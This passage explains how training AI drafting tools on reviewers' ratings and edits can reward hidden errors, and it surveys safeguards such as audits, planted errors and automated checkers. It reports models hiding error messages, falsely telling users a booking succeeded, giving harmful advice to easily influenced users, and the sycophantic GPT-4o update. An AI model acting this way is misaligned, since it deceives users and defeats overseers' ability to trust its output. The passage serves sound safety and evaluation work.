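apparent value = sum over possible situations of (probability the reviewer gives the situation) × (value of the output in that situation)

Suppose a patient asks whether he can take ibuprofen for a few days. His chart shows an abnormal kidney test, so he shouldn't. A nurse rates the draft replies one at a time and doesn't open the chart.

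The first draft reads, "Your last kidney test was abnormal, so please avoid ibuprofen and call us about another painkiller." It is correct but gives the patient no relief today, so let its value be 8. The nurse also values it at 8, because the draft mentions the test.

The second draft reads, "Yes, ibuprofen is fine for a few days." This reply is worth 10 for a patient with healthy kidneys and −10 for this patient. The draft gives the nurse no reason to suspect a kidney problem, and she assumes that only 5% of such patients have one, so its apparent value is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9.

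Training on her ratings therefore favours the harmful draft. If she put the chance of a problem at *p* instead of 5%, the harmful draft's apparent value would be 10 − 20*p*, so she would rate the correct draft higher only if *p* were above 10%. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: a model looks better to its evaluators partly because they overestimate it more. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. Their example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. If users assume that a log without errors means nothing went wrong, training will lead the assistant to hide errors.

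More suspicion doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose another patient has healthy kidneys and the short "yes" is the right answer, worth 10. A nurse who suspects a problem in 20% of cases would value it at only 6. A longer draft that lists the patient's test results to prove his kidneys are fine might be worth 9, because the patient has to read numbers he doesn't need. The nurse also rates it 9, so training favours the longer draft. Lang and colleagues call it overjustification when a model gives up some real value to make its good work visible.

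The paper proves that if the model that looks best to evaluators isn't actually the best, it must show at least one of these two faults compared with the best model. The proof assumes unlimited feedback and evaluators who are fairly rational about what they see, so real reviewers could do worse. DPO has the same problem because it learns from the same kind of judgement.

Developers could in principle correct for what reviewers can't see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* reports simple simulations in which a method that knew the evaluator's beliefs found the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed. To use this method, a hospital would need to know what each nurse assumes when a draft doesn't mention the kidneys, which seems unrealistic. Even knowing a nurse's beliefs perfectly sometimes isn't enough, because if she never sees anything that separates two situations,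 her ratings can't show how differently she values them.

### Training on users' reactions

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that only the assistant can see. Users tended to react badly when the assistant mentioned the error. After a few rounds of training, it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, though sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead.

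In another scenario, users asked for personal advice. Only 2% of them would give a thumbs-up to advice that encouraged a harmful habit, and the background descriptions of these users suggested that they were easily influenced. The model learned to give them harmful advice and to give almost everyone else normal advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

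A drafting tool could in theory treat its reviewers in a similar way. If the model's input shows which clinician will read the draft, for example through the name on her last note, training could make it less careful with clinicians who rarely make changes. Williams and colleagues point out that feedback from hired raters is safer in this respect, because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer.

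The researchers' attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false booking confirmations, but the trained model then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Mixing in standard safety data didn't help much in the advice scenario, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

All the users were simulated, mostly by the same small model that the researchers started training from, and the researchers picked scenarios where they expected trouble. The experiments therefore show that training can produce such strategies if the feedback rewards them, but not how often real people's feedback does.

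Meta has tested this on real users, with milder results. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a message with a heart, which happened for about 0.1% of messages. Across ten versions of the chatbot that nobody had directly optimized for hearts, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the real rate of hearts. Han and colleagues then added the predicted hearts to the training reward at two strengths and gave each version at least a million prompts from users.

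| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye again and again for no reason. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts and helpfulness had generally gone together, but training harder for hearts lowered helpfulness, a clear Goodhart effect. Han and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to limited training, since effort spent on one goal leaves less for the others.

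None of this was dangerous, and anyone who read the conversations could spot it. Misleading wording is harder to notice. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On political questions, vague "weasel words" also increased by about 10% and unverified claims by about 4%. The paper measured what the model wrote but did not test whether readers noticed that it was misleading.

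The best-known case outside a laboratory is OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, the company had recognized a problem, and it changed the model's system prompt late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

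The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so it isn't possible to say how much of the problem came from the ratings alone.

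Before release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. Like one of the training rewards, the A/B test measured user approval, so it was unlikely to expose a fault that users approved of.

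People noticed the sycophancy within days because it appeared in so many conversations. Composer's reward hacks were also detectable because they left visible traces in Cursor's data. If the sycophantic update had instead made a few factual errors more believable, the ratings and the A/B test would probably have looked just as good, and the problem would have been harder to notice.

### Ratings and edits as training signals

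Edits may be more informative than ratings. Misra and colleagues argue that people edit because they need the result, whereas companies usually pay raters to compare answers they will never use. A programmer whose code has to run has a good reason to fix it properly. The argument is weaker for a nurse, because it is the patient who takes the medicine, although the nurse is still professionally responsible for what she sends.

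Ratings can also be unstable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's choices after they had compared two texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. In a simulation, Wu then corrupted half of the preferences used to train a reward model. The model's score kept rising, but choosing answers by that score was no better than choosing at random. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in one large dataset, identical content received ratings across the entire scale, and suggests that people may have no real preference about routine answers. Some edits are better evidence of a preference, since a nurse who changes "two tablets" to "one tablet" almost certainly has a reason.

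Her edit also shows where the error was and what should replace it. A thumbs-down on a ten-sentence reply applies to all ten sentences, including the nine good ones. If she likes the reply overall, she might give it a thumbs-up but still correct the dose, and the rating would then reward the error that her edit removes.

Training on edits probably also encourages less flattery than training on ratings, at least when the text is for someone else. A chatbot can earn a thumbs-up by praising the person rating it, but a nurse would delete praise for herself from a message to a patient. A draft could still please her by agreeing with whatever she wrote in her last note.

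Edit logs cover far more drafts than voluntary ratings do, but an unedited draft is weaker evidence of approval than a heart, because a nurse can leave a draft unedited without choosing to react to it. If a company counts every unedited draft as approved, most of its extra data may be this weaker evidence.

A thumbs-down takes one click, while properly correcting a draft may take several minutes and require checking the chart. A tired reviewer may therefore give a thumbs-down to a draft that she wouldn't bother to rewrite.

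Neither ratings nor edits reveal errors that the reviewer can't see. A nurse who misses the harm in a reply about ibuprofen and rates it 9 out of 10 would also send it unedited.

The experiments on ratings apply more to some ways of training on edits than to others. SFT and DPO train the model on the corrected text, whereas reinforcement learning on edit cost reduces each correction to a single number, which makes it much more like training on ratings. If training on edits lowers the catch rate, the effect is most likely to appear first in models trained with a penalty on edit cost.

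## Safeguards: audits, planted errors and corrected training data

Edit logs do not record the errors that reviewers missed. The most direct way for a hospital or company to learn about those errors is an audit, in which someone checks a random sample of finished documents against the source, such as the patient's chart or the recording of the visit.

### Auditing finished documents

Suppose a hospital picks 400 AI drafts at random after clinicians have sent the final versions. Auditors compare each draft with its final version and find that clinicians corrected an error in 36 of them. They then check the final versions against the charts and find another 24 errors. If no draft had more than one error,

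catch rate = 36 / (36 + 24) = 60%

retained-error rate = 24 / 400 = 6%

With a sample this small, the true retained-error rate could easily be between about 4% and 8%, and the true catch rate between about 48% and 72%.

Auditors miss errors too. If they find only 80% of the retained errors, the real number is 30 instead of 24, and the catch rate is 55%. A second auditor who checks the same documents independently can help estimate how many errors were missed. Suppose the first finds 24 errors, the second finds 20, and 16 are on both lists. The second auditor has found two thirds of the errors the first one found. If her 20 are also two thirds of all the errors, there are 30 in total, two more than the 28 they found between them. This only works if the two auditors tend to miss different errors. If neither has heard that a vaccination guideline changed, outdated advice will appear on neither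 list, and the estimate will be too low.

Showing that errors are rare takes many audits. Lijo (2026) notes in *Counting the Bandages* that it takes about 3/*q* audits with no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below *q*. That is 300 documents for a rate of 1% and 3,000 for 0.1%. At ten minutes each, 3,000 audits would take 500 hours.

People also make mistakes when they write without AI, so a retained-error rate of 6% doesn't by itself show that the drafts add errors. Lijo recommends having auditors check work done with and without the tool, not knowing which is which, and dividing the time saved by the number of additional errors. In the New York hospital, replies that started from a draft took 24 seconds less. If they also contained three more errors per hundred, the hospital would save 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, for each additional error. That might be acceptable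 if the errors were misspelled names, but not if they were wrong doses.

An audit can also go out of date when the drafting model changes. In Lijo's mathematical model, a reviewer who sensibly weighs the time spent checking against the harm from errors checks less as the drafts improve. The retained-error rate then stays the same until the drafts are so good that checking is no longer worth the time. In the example, 15% of drafts contained an error. If a new drafting model halved that to 7.5% and retained errors stayed at 6%, the catch rate would have fallen from 60% to 20%. Real reviewers may not adjust this precisely, but a hospital shouldn't assume that last year's catch rate applies to this year's model.

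To calculate a catch rate, auditors need the original drafts, and some products haven't kept them. Axon's Draft One writes police reports from body-camera audio. In 2025, the digital-rights group EFF found that the software discarded each draft once the officer had finished with it. An Axon manager had explained that the company didn't want to "create more disclosure headaches for our customers". An auditor could still compare the final report with the recording, but couldn't tell which errors the officer had corrected or introduced. EFF reports that California has since passed a law requiring police departments to keep the first draft. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), departments can now choose to store the originals, but the setting is off by default.

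### Planting errors

A hospital can also measure the catch rate by planting known errors in drafts. If reviewers correct 60 of 100 planted errors, their catch rate for errors of that kind is about 60%, plus or minus ten percentage points.

Draft One has a setting that inserts obvious errors into reports. One of Axon's examples is "The international spy network was revealed to be a group of highly trained squirrels." The officer can't submit the report until they remove the sentence. *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024) quotes Axon's chief executive as conceding that most agencies said they wouldn't use the setting. In Colorado, the Frederick and Wheat Ridge departments use it, while Arvada and Westminster have turned it off, according to Westword's *RoboCop on Patrol*.

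The planted squirrels may get officers to read their drafts, but they are a poor measure of how many real errors officers catch. When Arvada police demonstrated Draft One to Westword, the software turned a "vape pen" into a "bank pen" and changed the surname Martines, which the caller had spelled out, to Martinez. The officer caught both errors, but another officer could spot a squirrel while skimming and still miss an error like "bank pen". The software also blocks every report that still contains a planted sentence, so the removal rate is always 100%. The rate of these blocked attempts would be more useful, but Axon's guide doesn't list them among the events that the software logs.

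Departments can also require officers to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words. This makes a higher edit rate the target, which is just as easy to game as a lower one. Moving words counts as changing them, so an officer could meet a 10% minimum in a 400-word report by moving 40 words to another paragraph.

Airports have much more experience with planted errors. Their X-ray systems add stored images of guns, knives and bombs to the X-rays of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags and record whether the screener raises the alarm. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these images from four years at a European airport. It compared the results with almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the same screeners. Screeners whose detection rate for planted images was one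 standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

Screeners found 79% of the real items but a larger share of the planted images. Planted errors in a hospital will probably also overstate the share of real errors that staff catch, unless the planted ones are as hard to spot.

Buser and colleagues needed about 100 images per screener to compare individuals even roughly. A nurse who reviews 40 drafts a day, with errors planted in 3% of them, would take about four months to see 100 planted errors. Twenty nurses together would see 100 in just over four days, so planted errors are more practical for measuring a team than for judging one person.

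Obvious planted errors can also teach reviewers to look for the wrong thing. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images. About a third looked unrealistic, for example because an object seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. Screeners may learn to spot bad image editing instead of weapons. Similarly, a nurse who knows that the planted error is always a wrong dose may check the dose and skim the rest. *Covert Testing*, an archived page from the US Transportation Security Administration, describes one remedy. Once officers consistently discover the testers' methods, the testers start again with harder ones.

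Deleting text is often a good way to plant an error. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in research papers, ten to a paper. Some of the best were deletions, such as removing the sentence that explained how a study had calculated its main measure. A hospital could delete the emergency warning from a patient message to measure how well reviewers notice omissions. It could also reuse errors that its auditors found in real messages. However, planted errors don't measure false alarms, so a reviewer who rewrote every sentence would get a perfect score.

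Planting errors may also raise the catch rate. People are less likely to notice things that rarely occur, which is one reason airports plant threats. Lijo found a similar effect in an AI reviewer that checked briefs containing nine figures each. When told the error rate was a tenth of its true level, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when told the true rate. This was one AI model with explicit costs in its instructions, so people may react less sharply. But if planted errors keep reviewers alert, the catch rate could fall again when the hospital stops planting them.

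The greatest danger is that a planted error reaches a patient. At a catch rate of 60%, nurses would send 40 of every 100 planted errors unless the software blocked those messages. Airport screeners who raise the alarm learn immediately whether the threat was planted, and if it was, they must examine the bag again without it. A drafting tool could similarly hold the message when the nurse presses "send", restore the correct text and prompt her to read it again. The second reading matters because reviewers may relax once they have dealt with the planted error.

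Software can fail, though, and EFF reports that a bug let officers bypass Draft One's safeguards against unread reports at least three times. It is therefore safer to plant dangerous errors in drafts for fictitious patients, as Biro and colleagues did in their simulation. Developers must also keep planted errors out of the training data.

### Correcting the training data

A developer that has estimated the catch rate can use that estimate to correct for missed errors in training. SFT treats a passage that the reviewer left alone as approved, while a more cautious method, called positive-unlabelled learning, treats it as unlabelled. The name refers to data made up of some confirmed cases (here, the errors that reviewers corrected) and many cases of unknown status.

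The correction weights each caught error by 1/*d*, where *d* is the catch rate. In the audited sample, *d* is 0.6, so each of the 36 caught errors counts as 1.67 errors, for a total of 60. The extra 0.67 accounts for errors that reviewers missed, which are among the 364 drafts that nobody corrected. Subtracting these 36 × 0.67 = 24 missed errors from 364 leaves 340, the true number of correct drafts.

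A developer can build the same subtraction into the training of a model that predicts whether a draft contains an error. Let *L*<sub>error</sub> be the training penalty for a draft if its label is "error", and *L*<sub>correct</sub> the penalty if its label is "correct". Each draft then contributes

(1/*d*) *L*<sub>error</sub> − (1/*d* − 1) *L*<sub>correct</sub> if the reviewer caught an error

*L*<sub>correct</sub> otherwise

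A draft with an error falls under the first line with probability *d* and under the second with probability 1 − *d*. Its average contribution is therefore

*L*<sub>error</sub> − (1 − *d*) *L*<sub>correct</sub> + (1 − *d*) *L*<sub>correct</sub> = *L*<sub>error</sub>

On average, training proceeds as if reviewers had caught every error.

Weights can also correct the balance between types of error. Suppose 100 drafts contain a wrong name, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and another 100 contain a wrong dose, which they catch 30% of the time. The log will contain 90 corrected names and 30 corrected doses, so DPO on the raw pairs would weight names three times as heavily. Dividing each count by its catch rate restores both to 100.

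The method assumes that the errors reviewers catch resemble the ones they miss. If nurses notice "20 tablets" but not "two tablets", giving more weight to corrections of the first error may do little to prevent the second. The method also needs an accurate catch rate. If the planted errors are so easy to spot that nurses appear to catch 90% of wrong doses when they really catch 30%, each correction gets a third of the weight it should have.

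Weighting fails when the catch rate is zero, because the weight would be 1/0 and there would be no corrections to apply it to. Very low catch rates make the estimate unreliable. With 100 errors and a catch rate of 60%, the weighted count is typically within about 8 of the true number. With a catch rate of 1%, reviewers catch one error on average and each caught error counts as 100, so the estimate might be 0, 100 or 200.

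Audits can fill this gap, because each error that reviewers missed and an auditor corrects becomes a training pair. If the hospital audits 400 of 10,000 documents at random, each pair represents 25 documents. This works even for kinds of error that reviewers never catch, as long as auditors sometimes catch them. There seems to be no published test of either correction on reviewers' edits, so their value in practice is unknown.

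### Automated checkers

An automated checker can review every draft, which is impractical for human auditors. The Stanford system in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* uses a language model to decide whether a draft contains an error and then to classify the error under one or more of 59 codes, such as a missed need for urgent care. The system also retrieves up to five similar past messages, with the clinicians' replies, to help the model judge what is normal in that clinic.

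A physician labelled the errors in 100 drafts for comparison.

| Checker's performance on specific error codes | Without past replies | With past replies |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of the physician's error labels that the checker also gave) | 0.294 | 0.578 |
| Precision (share of the checker's labels that the physician also gave) | 0.227 | 0.44 |

Adding past replies roughly doubled both figures, but the checker still missed 43 of the physician's 102 labels and added 75 that the physician didn't give. It often overlooked breaches of local procedures, which staff may never have written down, and wrongly called straightforward instructions ambiguous. Its sensitivity over all drafts is probably lower, because the full set had a smaller share of flagged drafts than the sample, so more of the errors would be in drafts that the checker passed.

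Even so, a checker this imperfect could help a lot. If it found 57.8% of the 24 errors that reviewers missed in the audited sample, and reviewers then corrected those, about 10 would remain and the retained-error rate would drop from 6% to 2.5%. Over all 400 drafts, it would raise about 35 true alarms and 44 false ones. This optimistically assumes that the checker finds the errors reviewers miss as often as the ones they catch. Reviewers might also check less carefully because they rely on it, or start to ignore it because more than half of its alarms are false.

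Using several checkers can help. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* found that different language models caught surprisingly different errors, although there may still be whole categories that all of them miss.

If a developer also uses the checker as a training reward, its verdict becomes a new proxy. Suppose the checker flags a wrong dose 90% of the time when the wording is "take two tablets", but only 20% of the time when it is "continue your usual two tablets". A model trained to avoid flags could learn to use the second wording instead of getting the dose right. And if clinicians at a hospital rarely include backup plans, as in the Dartmouth data, a draft without one will resemble the replies the checker retrieves, so the checker may not flag it. The checker can still be a useful reward, but the developer then needs another way to measure whether the drafts have improved, such as audits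 or a checker not used in training.

### Limiting how far training goes

Developers can also limit how hard they optimize. The RL formula for training on edits already penalizes drift from the original model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) over the new model's outputs and is zero if the model hasn't changed. Another option is early stopping, which means ending training before the reward reaches its maximum.

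The classic evidence for such limits is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao and colleagues (2022). They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller proxies to imitate it. As they optimized against a proxy, its score kept rising, while the score from the large model rose at first and then fell. When they optimized by choosing the best of several outputs, the true improvement followed a curve of the form

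improvement = *k*(*a* − *bk*), where *k* = √KL

The constant *a* determines how much optimization helps at first, and *b* determines how quickly it starts to do harm. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.1, the improvement peaks at a KL divergence of 25 and falls back to zero at 100.

Researchers later found a similar decline in DPO, which has no separate reward model, as Wang and colleagues report. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, then worked out how much drift a given amount of data can support. If *K* is the permitted KL divergence and *M* the number of comparisons in the training data, they prove that

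improvement ≤ σ√(2 min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)})

where σ is how much the quality of responses varies and *p* is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If *p* is 0.01, 10,000 comparisons support a KL divergence of about 5, and a million support about 10. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the limit on improvement by only 37%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form explained 97–99% of the variation in the results.

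These results may be too optimistic for training on edits. Aouad and colleagues allowed for random mistakes in the comparisons, which average out with more data. But reviewers who never notice a certain error make the same mistake every time, so a limit based on the number of edits would let the model drift too far.

A drift penalty also can't remove errors the original model already makes. In the earlier example of a clumsy correct draft and a well-phrased wrong one, a penalty ten times as strong would hold the share of wrong drafts to about 52% instead of 73%, but no penalty would bring it below the original 50%.

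A limit on KL divergence can also allow small but dangerous changes. Suppose one message in a hundred asks about a particular medicine, and training raises the chance of a wrong dose in the reply from 1% to 50%. If nothing else changes, the KL divergence averaged over all messages is about 0.016, far below a limit of 5.

Early stopping requires a measure of true quality. Gao and colleagues used the large reward model for this, but a hospital would have to audit documents from each version of the tool. With 400 documents per version and a retained-error rate of around 6%, the hospital could reliably detect only changes in that rate of more than about three percentage points.

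### Organizational rules

If a team audits twenty versions and keeps the one with the best result, it has started to optimize for the audit. A company should therefore keep at least one measure out of training, prompt selection, staff bonuses and vendor contracts. GitHub uses several metrics before each release, which is good practice, but more metrics help only if at least one doesn't share the reward's flaws.

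Airports come close to following this rule. Some reward or penalize screeners for their scores on planted images, which gives screeners a reason to learn what those images look like. Covert tests provide a separate measure, and Buser and colleagues argue that planted images shouldn't replace them.

The company still has to act on the measure it sets aside, for instance by withdrawing a model that leaves too many errors, and this creates some pressure to optimize for that measure too. Drawing a fresh sample for each audit and telling developers only whether the model passed would give them less to optimize against, but they would also learn less about what to fix.

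People who sell a product on its low edit rate shouldn't audit it, and they can include enthusiastic customers. EFF obtained an email in which a sergeant in Frederick, one of Draft One's first customers, described himself as "doing sales" for Axon because he demonstrated the software to other police departments. He would have been a poor choice of auditor, although the email doesn't show that he hid any errors, and his department is one of those that use the planted sentences.

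Auditors should also choose which documents they review. In 2024, Frederick police struggled to identify which of their reports Draft One had written, and EFF found that Axon had to supply the list from its internal records. A vendor that supplies the list could leave out the worst reports. Axon's 2026 guide describes usage reports that departments can run themselves.
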